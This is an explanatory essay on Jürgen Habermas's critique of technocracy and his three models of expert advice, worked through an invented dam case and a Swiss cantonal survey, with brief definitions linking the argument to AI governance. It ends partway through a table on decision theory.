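# Habermas's critique of technocracy and its application to AI decision-making

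## What was Habermas arguing against in the 1960s?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed his critique of technocracy, a set of arguments about the place of experts in democratic politics, in essays of the 1960s. Governments in the United States and Western Europe were giving scientific advisers a growing part in their planning, and several prominent West German sociologists held that modern technology left politicians little to decide. Habermas accepted that governments need expert knowledge. But he argued that some political questions, above all how people want to live together, have no expert answer, and that a society that hands them to experts takes them away from its citizens. The same dispute now arises over artificial intelligence (AI), as officials use AI systems to prepare decisions and a small number of companies decide how those systems should behave.

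### Habermas and the essays

Habermas was born in Düsseldorf in 1929. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, the Nazi state sent him to man defences on the western front shortly before the war ended, and he learned of the regime's crimes soon afterwards from broadcasts of the Nuremberg trials. In the 1950s he worked in Frankfurt as research assistant to Theodor Adorno, a founder of the school of social criticism known as Critical Theory. His first major book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), traced how newspapers, coffee houses and public meetings had once let citizens form a shared opinion on public affairs, and how commercial mass media had weakened that "public sphere". He became professor of philosophy and sociology in Frankfurt in 1964, and died in Starnberg, near Munich, on 14 March 2026, aged 96.

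Four essays carry most of the critique.

| Essay | German collection | English collection |
|---|---|---|
| "Dogmatism, Reason, and Decision" | *Theorie und Praxis* (1963) | *Theory and Practice* (1973) |
| "Technical Progress and the Social Life-World" | *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"* (1968) | *Toward a Rational Society* (1970), chapter 4 |
| "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion" | *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"* (1968) | *Toward a Rational Society* (1970), chapter 5 |
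| "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" | *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"* (1968) | *Toward a Rational Society* (1970), chapter 6 |

Some reference works date *Theorie und Praxis* to 1971, the year of a later edition. *Toward a Rational Society* is a selection for English readers, and its first three chapters deal with universities and student protest. Habermas was writing for students who wanted more say in how institutions ran, though he also criticised the militant wing of their movement. The title essay of the 1968 book came out in the magazine *Merkur* that July. Voskuhl (2014), in *Emancipation in the Industrial Age*, points out that the title then ended in a question mark, which Habermas dropped from the book without explanation. Suhrkamp's description of the book, *Technology and Science as »Ideology«*, quotes Habermas's aim of bringing technical control "back under the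 consensus of acting and negotiating citizens".

### Schelsky and the technical state

The word "technocracy" was already ambiguous when Habermas took it up. The philosopher Hermann Lübbe complained that listeners could not know in advance which problem a speaker meant by it. Haring (2010), in *Herrschaft der Experten oder Herrschaft des Sachzwangs?*, distinguishes two uses. In the older one, technocracy is rule by experts, and its advocates wanted it. The French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon argued in the early nineteenth century that a nation could lose its rulers overnight without political harm, but would need a generation to recover from losing its scientists, engineers and craftsmen. A century later, the American economist Thorstein Veblen called for a "soviet of technicians" to run industry. The West German debate, which ran from the 1950s to the early 1970s, centered on the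 newer use, in which technocracy means that nobody rules because circumstances leave only one sensible course.

Belief in planning was common in those years on both the left and the right, in West Germany and abroad. According to Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik (2011), West Germany differed in having a "technocratic conservatism", whose main figures were the sociologists Hans Freyer and Helmut Schelsky, the philosopher Arnold Gehlen and the jurist Ernst Forsthoff. German conservatives had often regarded modern technology as a threat to inherited values, but this group came to accept it. The historian Dirk van Laak, whom Voskuhl quotes, judges that the group influenced the country after 1945 more deeply than any other branch of conservatism.

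The central text was Schelsky's lecture "Man in Scientific Civilization", which he gave on 15 March 1961 to a research association in North Rhine-Westphalia. He discussed the state only to illustrate a broader claim about human beings in industrial society, but his readers argued about the state.

Schelsky began from Gehlen's view that a human being is a "deficient being", poorly equipped by nature and obliged to make tools that stand in for missing organs. Schelsky thought technology had since become a way of thinking as well as a set of tools. An engineer breaks an object or an action down into elements that do not occur in that form in nature, then recombines them for the greatest possible efficiency. If that procedure works, each problem ultimately has one best solution, which Schelsky called, in English, "the best one way". People had meanwhile extended the procedure from machines to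 human affairs through applied psychology and the theory of organisation.

The argument then describes a cycle. Every technical success changes how people live and so creates a social or psychological problem. Because the problem has a technical origin, only a technical solution will fit it, and that solution changes life again. Mass car ownership illustrates this, though the example is not Schelsky's. Cars cause congestion, engineers build bigger roads to relieve it, shops and homes then move further apart, and more people need a car. The German term for the pressure this cycle puts on people is *Sachzwang* (plural *Sachzwänge*), an objective constraint that comes from the matter itself rather than from anyone's will. Long-range planning becomes impossible because nobody can foresee the next problem, and the available means end up determining the goals.

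Schelsky then applied this to government. Where there is one best solution, a politician has nothing to decide and can only find it and carry it out. In Schelsky's words, nobody "rules" any more; an apparatus is running, and somebody has to operate it properly. Parliament checks whether the measures are technically sound. The people become an "object of state techniques", and the remaining task of politics is to win their assent to steps that would be necessary anyway. Elections and parties can continue as empty forms. Schelsky concluded that the technical state removes the substance of democracy "without being anti-democratic". He avoided calling this technocracy because, on his account, the experts do not rule either.

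In 1961, Habermas saw West Germany as a "state of interest groups", in which experts still contradicted one another and a minister could choose between their reports. He did not say that the country was already a technocracy, but he expected that choice to shrink as the sciences improved.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had described a process similar to the one Schelsky described in 1954, in the book translated into English as *The Technological Society*. Under the heading "Automatism of Technical Choice", Ellul argued that once people can calculate which method is most efficient, they no longer really choose among methods. He deplored this, while Schelsky presented himself as a neutral observer. Haring doubts this neutrality, since Schelsky complained that interest groups obstructed the common good by blocking efficient solutions, a complaint that assumes efficiency matters more than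 bargaining.

The reply came mostly from a younger generation of social scientists on the left, among them Claus Offe and Dieter Senghaas. According to Greven (1987), in *"Technischer Staat" als Ideologie und Utopie*, they turned the discussion into one about how far West Germany could become more democratic. Greven himself objects that even engineers seldom find a single best solution to a complex problem, and that the supposed best is often just the most profitable under present conditions. Engineers can at least compare designs by a shared measure, such as energy use, but he argues that people who disagree about values have no such measure. He lists decisions West Germans were then fighting over, including the Kalkar nuclear reactor, the abortion law and membership of NATO, and asks how anybody could believe that a law of technology settles them. He also notes that Schelsky, who otherwise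 insisted on empirical sociology, never tested his main premise.

Haring adds that a technical possibility does not have to become a practice, since Germany restricted research on embryonic stem cells on ethical grounds. Haring also suspects that politicians often pick experts who will support what they already plan to do. If so, the growing number of advisers is poor evidence that experts have gained power.

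Schelsky's thesis, then, fails to explain how governments make decisions, but it better describes how they justify them. Both critics observe that officials appeal to constraints to shield a decision from criticism, and people who never see the bargaining may well believe them. Habermas was interested in this kind of justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how advisers treat economic growth, social stability and national security as objective necessities and discuss only how to secure them. Questions about what kind of growth people want, or whose security is at stake, drop out of the debate before anyone has argued about them.

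### Systems analysis and planning in practice

When Schelsky gave his lecture, a working model of expert government was just taking shape in Washington. Its methods went back to the Second World War, when scientists in Britain and the United States did "operations research" for the armed forces, using statistics to find the best use of existing equipment, such as the right size for a convoy. After the war, the US Air Force kept such researchers at work in the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. RAND's staff moved on to harder problems, chiefly choosing among weapons and plans for years ahead, and called their method systems analysis.

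Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, and his colleague Roland McKean set the method out in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960). An analysis has five elements:

- an objective
- the alternative ways of reaching it
- the cost of each alternative
- a model that predicts what each would achieve
- a criterion for choosing among them

RAND's best-known application came in the early 1950s, when Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues compared ways of basing American bombers. Air Force planners had assumed the bombers should fly from overseas bases near the Soviet Union. The analysts calculated what each arrangement would cost and how many aircraft would survive a surprise attack. They concluded the bombers should stay in the United States and use the overseas bases only to refuel.

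This was an improvement on habit and on rivalry between generals, which explains why the method spread. But the results depend heavily on the criterion. If analysts rank bomber fleets by targets destroyed per dollar, they leave out the lives of the crews until somebody assigns those lives a value. No such ranking can settle whether the country should be threatening those targets.

In January 1961 Robert McNamara became US Secretary of Defense and made Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller. Hitch introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, known as program budgeting. Until then each armed service had drawn up its own budget under headings such as personnel, procurement and construction. Hitch grouped spending by purpose. The Navy's Polaris missiles were now in the same program as the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, because all served nuclear retaliation. Planners projected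 costs several years ahead, and officials could see what each purpose cost and whether a different mix of forces would serve it more cheaply. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered the civilian departments to adopt the system too, so that health, education and welfare programs were compared in the same way. Habermas called the wider trend the "scientization of politics", meaning the growing reliance of political decisions on scientific advice and formal methods.

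Habermas learned of these methods partly through the Study Group for Systems Research (*Studiengruppe für Systemforschung*), which worked on research planning and policy advice in Heidelberg from 1958 to 1975. Its leading members included Helmut Krauch, a scientist who later became professor of system design in Kassel, and Horst Rittel, who taught operations research and cybernetics (the study of control by feedback) at the design school in Ulm. *Why Horst W. J. Rittel Matters* (2006) likens Rittel to a funnel through which wartime methods reached the design professions. In 1966, Krauch, Rittel and their colleague Werner Kunz published a study of how American research institutes set goals and planned their work.

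Habermas read Krauch and Rittel and drew on them when he criticised formal decision methods. They were useful to him because they knew the techniques well and did not oversell them. Krauch had publicly opposed the idea of a technical state soon after Schelsky's lecture. Rittel is now best known for a 1973 article in which he and the American planner Melvin Webber argued that social planning problems have no definitive formulation and no simply correct solution, since the people affected disagree about what the problem is. Some of the doubts about technocracy thus came from practitioners, and Habermas objected to the claim that their methods could replace political argument.

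### Two kinds of question, two kinds of action

Habermas challenged that claim by distinguishing technical questions from practical ones. Technical questions are about the best means to a goal that people already have, while practical questions are about how people should live together and which goals they should pursue. For example, a town council might want to cut five minutes from the bus journey between two districts. Choosing the route and traffic lights that would achieve this is a technical question, and a traffic engineer can answer it better than the councillors can. But deciding whether the high street should mainly serve through traffic or the people who live on it is a practical question. The engineer can explain the effects of each choice, but has no more say in the decision than any other voter.

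Habermas's term "practical" can easily confuse English readers. In everyday English the word means something like "useful" or "down to earth", which is close to what Habermas calls technical. According to Voskuhl, Habermas's translator Jeremy Shapiro warned that the German *praktisch* refers in these essays to ethics, politics and the good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces the distinction between technical and practical to Aristotle, who separated *techne*, the skill of making things, from *praxis*, the conduct of life among others.

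Most policies raise both technical and practical questions, and Habermas did not think a ministry could neatly separate them. He thought that people can give each other reasons about goals and sometimes change their minds. Many of his opponents in the "positivism dispute", a 1960s quarrel over whether the social sciences should follow the model of the natural sciences, thought practical questions were a matter of taste. In their view, science deals only in facts, so values are mere preferences that an adviser has to accept as given. Habermas's whole critique depends on people being able to reason about goals. If they could not, public debate could only count preferences, and a good survey could replace it.

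His other distinction concerns action and starts from Max Weber, the founding figure of German sociology, with whom Habermas opens *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"?*. Weber had described modern history as "rationalization", the spread of standards of rational decision to more and more areas of life, such as business, law and administration. He also feared the result. *The Two Nightmares of Jürgen Habermas*, an obituary essay in Persuasion, sums up this fear as great powers of control together with an inability to deliberate about goals. Habermas replied that Weber had described only one kind of rationality.

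In purposive-rational action, which Habermas also calls "work", people choose efficient means or strategies for given goals. A cyclist mending a puncture acts this way, as does a shopkeeper who sets a price by anticipating what a competitor will charge. In communicative action, which Habermas calls "interaction" in his 1960s essays, people coordinate through mutual understanding and shared norms. Flatmates act communicatively when they agree on quiet hours and keep to them because they agreed. A technical mistake makes an action fail, so if the cyclist skips a step, the tyre goes flat again. A flatmate who plays the drums at midnight has made no technical mistake, but he has broken a shared norm, so the others can reproach him and he owes them an explanation.

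Habermas accepted work in this sense. He regarded the technical control of nature as an interest of the whole human species, unlike his fellow critical theorist Herbert Marcuse, who tied it to capitalism. He objected to officials treating practical questions as technical ones. When they do, they replace an agreement among citizens with a calculation about them, and the citizens have no occasion to object because they were never consulted. In the flatmates' case, a landlord might measure noise levels, work out which tenants pay most reliably, and set the quiet hours to suit those tenants. Even if the hours were sensible, the tenants would have lost the standing to call them unfair.

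Some people on Habermas's side of the debate doubted that the distinction was safe. Greven argues that Habermas himself belongs to the tradition of the technical state, because his later work assigns the economy and the state administration to a "system" with its own purposive rationality, which critics may no longer question from within. This criticism is aimed at *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). It goes too far if applied to the 1960s essays, in which Habermas wanted public discussion to extend to the use of technology itself. But it identifies a risk in any sharp line between two kinds of action, because whoever draws the line also decides which matters experts may settle alone, and that is itself a practical question.

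### Alignment, AI governance and frontier AI

The present dispute over AI has its own vocabulary. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue intended goals or follow intended values. Examples include training a chatbot to answer honestly and testing whether a system that writes software stays within the task its user set. *AI governance* covers the laws, standards, company policies and public bodies through which people direct and limit the development and use of AI, from a statute that requires safety tests to a firm's own rules on when to release a product. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can draft a letter, write a program and summarise a medical study. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Only a few companies can afford to build frontier models, which is why much of the argument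 about who should decide concerns these companies.

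## What are his three models of experts and politics?

Habermas set out the models in "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion", first published in 1964 in a volume for the Zurich philosopher Hans Barth. Many later authors date the essay to 1968, when Habermas reprinted it. The Swiss political scientist Fritz Sager dates it to 1963 in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (2007).

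States had employed trained officials for centuries, mostly lawyers and soldiers, but Habermas observed that ministers and generals had regularly asked scientists what to do only since the Second World War. He saw this as a second stage of the rationalization that Weber had described, because scientists now helped choose the strategy. He called it a tendency rather than an accomplished fact, and pointed to the growth of government research contracts and advisory bodies. He wanted to know how experts and politicians divide the work of deciding, and what that division leaves for citizens to do.

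Habermas linked each of his three answers to particular thinkers, most of them familiar from the German debate. The exception is John Dewey (1859–1952), an American pragmatist philosopher who held that people test their ideas, including ideas about what is good, by acting on them.

| | Decisionistic model | Technocratic model | Pragmatistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Politicians choose the goals, experts supply facts and means | Experts find what circumstances require, politicians carry it out | Experts and politicians correct each other's goals and means |
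| Where legitimacy comes from | Voters' periodic approval of their leaders | Success in reaching goals that everyone supposedly has to accept | Reasons that hold up in public discussion |
| What the public does | Elects and dismisses leaders | Checks, at most, that officials are competent | Debates its needs and the uses of technology |
| Whom Habermas has in mind | Weber, Lübbe | Schelsky | Dewey |

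An invented case helps show the differences. A mountain region expects to run short of electricity. The best site for a hydroelectric dam is a valley with a village of three hundred people, a church and the hay meadows that feed the local dairy herds. The government must decide whether to flood the valley.

### Weber and the choice of goals

Weber gave officials and politicians different duties. An official who disagrees with an order may say so, but must then carry it out as faithfully as if it matched his own convictions. A politician takes sides, fights for a cause and is personally responsible for the outcome. Scientists can tell the politician which means will reach a goal, what side effects to expect and where two goals conflict. Weber thought they could not tell him which goal to prefer, because people's ultimate values conflict and nobody can rank them by argument. Someone therefore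 has to decide, which is why the model is called decisionistic.

In the valley, the energy minister asks engineers to compare three dam heights. The engineers' only task is to report how much electricity each dam would produce, what it would cost and how many houses it would flood. The minister cares more about industrial growth than about the village and orders the highest dam. When villagers ask why growth should count for more, the minister can describe what growth will bring but has no argument for valuing it above their homes. The villagers can vote for someone else in two years.

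One advantage of this arrangement is that everyone knows who decided to flood the valley. The engineers cannot present their own preference as a finding, and the minister cannot blame them for the decision.

Habermas objected that the reasoning stops short of values. The engineers carefully calculate the volume of concrete, but nobody examines the preference that makes the highest dam the best one. Weber thought this limit followed from the nature of values, while Habermas saw it as the same contestable assumption he attacked in the positivism dispute.

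The model also often gets the order of events wrong. In it, politicians pick a goal and then ask how to reach it, but they may first need scientists to tell them that a problem exists. Kowarsch (2010), writing on scientific advice to governments, gives the example of climate change. Without research on its causes, risks and remedies, politicians would act more or less blindly, if they noticed it at all. So when a government adopts a climate goal, scientific knowledge has already shaped that goal.

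Habermas also objected that if goals cannot be settled by argument, voters have nothing to discuss with their leaders about them. They can only choose who will set the goals. Habermas compared such elections to acclamation, in which a crowd cheers a leader or stays silent. He found the same view in the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who defined democracy as a competition between leaders for votes.

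Holding more votes would not fix this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that decisionistic leaders can also base policy on the sum of people's preferences instead of choosing between values themselves. If the region held a referendum on the dam and everybody voted for what they had wanted at the start, the people would replace the minister but decide in the same way, because nobody would have to give a reason or listen to one.

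### Schelsky and the missing necessity

Weber's division of labour assumed that experts handle only the means. By the early 1960s this looked out of date, since systems analysts were comparing whole strategies and advising on which to adopt. In the technocratic model, Schelsky's technical state, experts and politicians reverse roles. Politicians still formally make the decisions, but Habermas called their power to decide fictitious, a stopgap until the analysis is complete.

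In this version of the valley's story, the region's planning office forecasts that demand for electricity will grow by 4 per cent a year. It compares the dam with a coal-fired power station and with imports, and finds the dam cheapest. The planners conclude that the region has no alternative. The minister agrees, because the other option seems to be power cuts. Officials then hold a meeting in the village hall to explain the compensation scheme. No one ever claims that growth matters more than the village, so no one has to defend that claim.

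Habermas made two objections to this picture, the first of which was to the idea of necessity itself. Technical progress seems to have its own momentum only because people do not examine the interests that steer it. In the valley, half of the forecast growth comes from an aluminium smelter that buys electricity below cost. A former minister agreed to that tariff, and the present one could renegotiate it. The planners' "constraint" is therefore partly an old political decision that people no longer recognise as one.

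His second point is that reasoning about means does not extend smoothly into reasoning about goals. The planners needed values before they could calculate. They entered the houses at their market price but entered nothing for the church, the graves, or the neighbours who would no longer live near one another, because these have no market price. Leaving them out valued them at zero. More elaborate scoring methods would use other numbers, but somebody would still have to choose them.

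This led Habermas to a dilemma. Calculation always leaves some questions unanswered. Either people can reason about these questions in some other way, or they can give no reasons at all, and the politician has to decide as Weber said. The technocratic model therefore has no stable position of its own, because a technocrat who is asked where the model's values come from has to become a decisionist or start discussing goals.

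The technocratic model is worse for citizens than Weber's. Under Weber's model, voters who choose a leader at least choose between different aims. If circumstances determine the policy, voters can only judge whether the staff are qualified, and it would not matter which of two equally competent teams won. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legitimacy that remains is the kind politicians earn by finding good advice and following it. The villagers might get an honest minister and a sound dam this way, but they would have no chance to ask what the dam was for.

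Habermas's argument is about what the experts' calculation leaves out, not whether experts decide badly. Nobody should put the thickness of the dam wall to a vote, and a planning office may well look further ahead than a minister facing an election. Evidence that expert government gets good results would not refute the argument, because Habermas does not predict poor ones.

### Lübbe's defence of decision

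In a 1962 article on the political theory of technocracy, Lübbe rejected Schelsky's picture as firmly as Habermas did. He thought that experts who present their plans as the logic of the situation are engaged in politics and disguising it. But his conclusion favoured Weber. In his view, as analysts improve their methods, they remove everything that can be calculated from a decision, leaving only pure choice. The politician then has less to decide and is more alone in deciding it.

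Habermas granted that this described how governments worked, especially in Washington, where analysts prepared the options in great detail and then somebody chose. But he denied that logic required the discussion to end at that point. If officials stop reasoning once the calculation is done, that is a social fact, and one can ask who benefits from it.

In essays of the later 1960s and the 1970s, Lübbe gave decision a stronger defence, with two main arguments. The first is that people often have to act before they have sufficient reasons, and waiting has consequences too. If the shortage will arrive in six years and a dam takes five years to build, a region that debates for two years has in effect decided against the dam. Choosing under such pressure is not irrational.

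Lübbe's second argument is that a majority vote settles what is binding without settling what is true. A villager who loses the vote has to move, but is still free to think the majority wrong and to say so. If a law instead drew its authority from being the result of the better argument, anyone who still opposed it would seem to be resisting reason. On this view, voting protects dissenters, while a politics that seeks rational agreement may pressure them to agree.

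Lübbe also had a historical case against the hope of doing without politics. In *Technokratie* (1998), he defines technocracy as the idea of abolishing politics by replacing rulers with the laws of the matter. He begins with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a utopia of the 1620s in which the public squares hold statues of inventors and discoverers instead of armed princes. He ends with Lenin, who reduced politics to how to share out what society produces. Once industry produced enough, everyone could take what they needed and the state would wither away. Lübbe reads Lenin's formula that communism is Soviet power plus electricity as a short version of this idea. While scarcity lasted, the state remained indispensable as an instrument of repression.

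In the same lecture, Lübbe disputes the view, common among Habermas's Frankfurt colleagues, that technical experts serve any master and never think about goals. He points out that the leading advocates of technocracy were planners with definite ideas about a better world. This is a fair correction to Max Horkheimer, the older Critical Theorist who made "instrumental reason" a term of reproach, but it does little to weaken Habermas's models. Habermas complained that technocrats leave their values unstated, and Lübbe's examples confirm that they had values.

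Lübbe did not object to expert advice as such. In *Wissenschaft und Kulturpolitik* (1971), a paper for a congress of educational researchers in Berlin, he defended the "technocratic" (his quotation marks) form of cooperation between science and policy. A decisionist can do this consistently, since he wants experts to advise on means and politicians to answer for goals.

Lübbe is right that discussions have to end, and Habermas says little in his essay about how they should. But a deadline does not make the preceding argument pointless. Judges also have to reach a verdict by a certain date and may disagree among themselves, yet they still owe the parties their reasons. The argument about dissent actually supports Habermas. A villager who insists that the majority was wrong believes that some goals are better justified than others. If goals were purely a matter of choice, the majority could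 not be mistaken about them, and the dissenter would only have been outvoted on a question of taste. Lübbe has shown that politics needs a decision after the discussion, but not that goals lie outside the discussion.

### Dewey and the revision of goals

The pragmatistic model works only if people can reason about goals. Dewey explained how they do this. People seldom know exactly what they want before they consider what it would take to get it, so learning what a goal requires and what side effects it has is part of learning whether it is worth having. He also explained why experts cannot do this for everyone else, comparing the public to someone wearing a shoe, who knows where it pinches even though the shoemaker knows better how to mend it.

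Habermas described a two-way exchange. People's needs and values guide researchers towards some techniques rather than others, and these values should be stated openly, since they will influence research anyway. In return, new technical knowledge lets people test their values. They may find that they can have what they want, or that getting it would mean giving up too much. They may also find that a sacrifice they had always regarded as noble or unavoidable is no longer necessary. They then keep some values unchanged and reword or abandon others.

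In the valley example, suppose the government publishes the forecast before making a decision and sends the planners to defend it at open meetings. A teacher from the village asks exactly when the electricity will run short. The engineers answer that it will happen on about thirty winter evenings a year, when households are heating their homes and the smelter is running at full load.

That answer changes the goal. Until then, everyone had talked about needing more electricity. It turns out that people in the region want to get through those thirty evenings with warm homes and without layoffs at the smelter.

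With a new goal, the engineers have new options to study. They had compared dams by yearly output because they were told to. Now they look at paying the smelter to cut its load for a few hours at a time, insulating the oldest houses, and building a much lower dam that would store autumn rain for winter evenings. The low dam ranks poorly on yearly output, so nobody had drawn it before.

The villagers revise their position too. At the first meeting, they had demanded that nothing in the valley change. A hydrologist shows them that the river floods the lower houses about once in twenty years and that a low dam would prevent this. When they argue over which land the reservoir could cover, they find that they disagree among themselves. Some care most about the church. The farmers say that without the best meadows the herds will go, the young families will follow, and the church will stand empty.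 Most of the village comes to think that keeping families there matters more than keeping every field. The engineers then move the dam upstream, at some extra cost, to spare those meadows.

The regional assembly finally votes for the low dam by a modest majority. The dam will flood two farms, and their owners still object. The assembly can tell them why it chose the dam, and they had a chance to contest each reason.

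Neither the minister choosing among three dam heights nor the planning office comparing costs could have found this solution, because it became available only when people changed the question. When nobody discusses a goal, it is often badly described, and experts then efficiently solve the wrong problem. This is the strongest argument for the pragmatistic model, because it holds even for someone who cares only about good results.

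This story is a favourable case, however. The smelter could have sent better speakers than the village. The meetings could have dragged on until the power cuts began, or the richer farmers could have spoken for everyone. The region might also have discussed the matter just as openly and chosen the high dam. The example shows that discussion can change both the goal and the technical options, but how often it does so depends on conditions that Habermas went on to examine.

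### Translation and its obstacles

Experts and citizens can correct each other only if they understand each other. When the hydrologist speaks of a flood with a twenty-year return period, residents may think they are safe for twenty years after the last one. The hydrologist needs to explain that the chance is about one in twenty every year, and that two floods can come in successive winters. It is at least as hard to translate what residents want into terms an engineer can use. An engineer cannot design for "We want the village to stay alive" until it is restated as specifics, such as a number of households, a quantity of hay or a journey to school. Each of these leaves something out, so the engineer has to go back and ask residents whether it still captures what they meant.

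Translation of this kind goes beyond popularizing science. A reader can follow a clear article on how dams work and still not know what a particular dam would mean for her family. Habermas was concerned with this further step, in which people interpret a finding in light of their own situation and decide what to make of it.

Habermas found a working example in a study by the Heidelberg group around Krauch, which had examined how the US Air Force commissioned research. An officer would bring an institute a vaguely described need. He and the project director would talk until they had turned it into a problem that scientists could work on, and they kept talking after the work began. The officer often discovered what he needed only when he saw a possible solution. Habermas took this as evidence that goals and techniques can shape each other through discussion, and that hard-headed organisations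 already relied on it. But the discussion was between a client and a contractor, without taxpayers or anyone who might live near the resulting weapons.

Dewey assumed that a wider public could join in without much difficulty, with common sense as the shared language. Habermas considered this naive and named several obstacles.

One obstacle is secrecy. Much of the research with the gravest consequences was military, and governments kept the results from the public, who most needed to discuss them. Another is the bureaucratic organisation of research. A nineteenth-century scholar wrote for students and educated readers, so explaining the research was part of the work. A researcher in a large institute writes a report for the agency that ordered it and may never address anyone else. Specialisation is a further obstacle, since scientists in neighbouring fields can hardly follow one another's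 work.

Habermas thought the most serious obstacle was the public itself, which had come to watch politics instead of arguing about it. Even if expert knowledge were perfectly translated for the public, few people would engage with it. By the 1960s he thought that this passivity had a political function. A government that settles practical questions internally benefits when citizens do not raise them, and it offers them spectacle and an occasional chance to show approval.

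Habermas did see some movement toward the pragmatistic model. Krauch had noticed that physicists were learning about other disciplines from magazines and newspaper science pages, because specialists could no longer read each other's journals. Coverage that helps a physicist understand a chemist's work will also help a lay reader. Some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb had also argued publicly about what governments should do with it. Still, Habermas concluded that the conditions for the pragmatistic model were largely missing. He offered it as a standard for judging existing arrangements and did not claim that any country met it.

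The comparison between the models is somewhat uneven. Habermas describes decisionism and technocracy with all the faults of real governments, but he describes the pragmatistic model as it would work under good conditions. A fairer test would be to find places where officials, scientists and politicians do share decisions and assess how well they do.

### Alcohol policy in the Swiss cantons

Researchers on policy advice have long used Habermas's scheme, or variants of it, to classify what they observe. GERICS, a German climate service centre, presents three classic models of the relation between science and politics, using sustainability research as its example, and extends them to advice for society as a whole. Sager tried to measure the models' effects. He argued that they are distinct modes of governance that exist in practice, and looked for them in the alcohol prevention policies of the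 Swiss cantons.

Switzerland suits such a comparison because its 26 cantons share a national framework but use their wide powers over prevention very differently. In *Verwaltung, Politik und Wissenschaft in der kantonalen Alkoholprävention*, Sager (2004) describes sending a fifteen-page questionnaire to the responsible office in each canton in the summer of 1999. Twenty-one offices replied, usually through their head.

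He split the technocratic model in two, because civil servants and scientists are different kinds of expert. That gave him four arrangements, and he scored each canton on all of them:

- **Decisionistic:** the cantonal government sets the course without consulting its administration, parliament has a decisive influence, and science plays no part for politicians.
- **Pragmatic:** the government consults its administration closely, parliament acts through the budget but not on content, and scientific findings reach politics with a delay.
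- **Administrative technocracy:** civil servants have wide discretion and often point the politicians in a direction.
- **Scientific technocracy:** the office defines its own tasks, parliament has no influence, and scientific findings reach politics quickly.

He measured success in two ways. The first was the breadth of the policy, based on officials' ratings of how important 17 measures, from advice centres to price controls, were in their canton. Research on alcohol policy suggests that combinations of measures work better than any single one. The second was whether the respondent agreed, yes or no, that the canton could reach the goals it had set itself.

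Sager used a coefficient called Kendall's tau-b to relate the arrangements to the results. It compares the cantons two at a time and measures how consistently the one that scores higher on an arrangement also scores higher on the result. A value of 1 means a perfect match, −1 a perfect reversal, and 0 no pattern. He treated values of at least 0.3 in either direction as worth reporting.

| Arrangement | Breadth of policy | Canton reaches its goals |
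|---|---|---|
| Decisionistic | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Pragmatic | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| Administrative technocracy | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Scientific technocracy | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Cantons with a powerful administration had the broadest policies, and cantons where scientists or politicians dominated were more likely to report that they reached their goals. From both results, Sager concluded that a dominant administration with close ties to science did best. The pragmatic arrangement, the closest in the survey to the model Habermas preferred, had negative figures on both measures.

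His explanation draws on interviews with experts. Prevention takes years to show results, and politicians need results sooner. One interviewee also said that taxpayers are more willing to pay for a twenty-year-old drug addict on the street than for a lonely, long-unemployed alcoholic of fifty, because she arouses far more pity. Officials who do not depend on voters can still attend to alcoholics. Consistent with this explanation, cantons where politicians dominated put more weight on treating individuals and groups at risk, which produces cases that politicians can point to.

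This is a serious argument for technocracy, and Habermas's essay does not readily answer it. Public discussion can neglect people whom the public does not care about. But the figures are weak evidence. Only one of the eight coefficients, the 0.39, is statistically significant, and only at a lenient threshold. At that threshold, eight unrelated pairs of variables would produce nearly one such result by chance. Sager replies that 21 of 26 cantons is almost the full set, so the figures at least describe Switzerland in 1999. They still cannot show that an arrangement caused a result, because he did not control for differences such as a canton's wealth or size. He acknowledges this, as well as the small number of cases and his inability to check officials' answers against what their cantons did.

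The headline finding is also weaker than it sounds because Sager combined two separate results, one linking administration to breadth and the other linking science to goals. He did not test whether cantons with both features outperformed the rest, and the two features were barely associated (0.12).

The survey's deeper problem as a test of Habermas is how it measures the pragmatic model. None of the three items measures whether citizens took part. The survey counts slow uptake of science as a sign of pragmatism and quick uptake as a sign of technocracy, although Habermas's pragmatic model depends on a lively exchange between scientists and politicians. The low scores therefore describe cantons where government and administration consulted each other closely but were slow to take up science. They may still be a warning, since Sager suggests that scientists and politicians both reach their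 goals when they have enough freedom to act, and shared control may reduce that freedom.

The measures of success have a similar problem. Whether a canton reaches its own goals is a technical question in Habermas's sense, since it takes the goals as given. A canton whose citizens debated alcohol policy and adopted more demanding goals could score worse as a result. The survey cannot measure the main benefit Habermas expected from discussion, a better understanding of what the goals should be.

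Twelve of the 21 cantons reported that new scientific findings entered political practice only after long delays, and nine reported that politicians generally ignored such findings. Only three described a quick and intensive exchange. Thirty-five years after Habermas wrote about the scientization of politics, it had barely reached this area of public health. Where civil servants did dominate, Sager saw a loss of democratic legitimacy. They may have been right to spend money on the lonely fifty-year-old alcoholic, but nobody had asked voters to consider whether he deserved it.

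## What did he make of decision theory, game theory and cybernetics?

Sager's officials had to judge for themselves whether the lonely alcoholic mattered as much as the young addict. By the early 1960s analysts were developing mathematical methods intended to make such judgements rational, and Habermas examined these methods in "Dogmatism, Reason, and Decision" (1963).

The essay begins with the Enlightenment, when the eighteenth-century philosopher Baron d'Holbach attacked superstition and expected reason to show people both what was true and how to live better. Habermas argued that modern science still attacked superstition but no longer tried to show people how to live. In his view, scientists now regarded value judgements as another kind of dogma and left them to somebody's decision. *Theory and Practice*, the collection that contains the essay, follows this change over a longer period.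 It describes how politics, which Aristotle had tied to the character of citizens, became a technical discipline of prediction and control.

Habermas distinguished four levels of rationalization, each extending technical control further than the one before. He numbered them, but this report uses short names to make them easier to follow.

| Level | What people work out | What happens to values |
|---|---|---|
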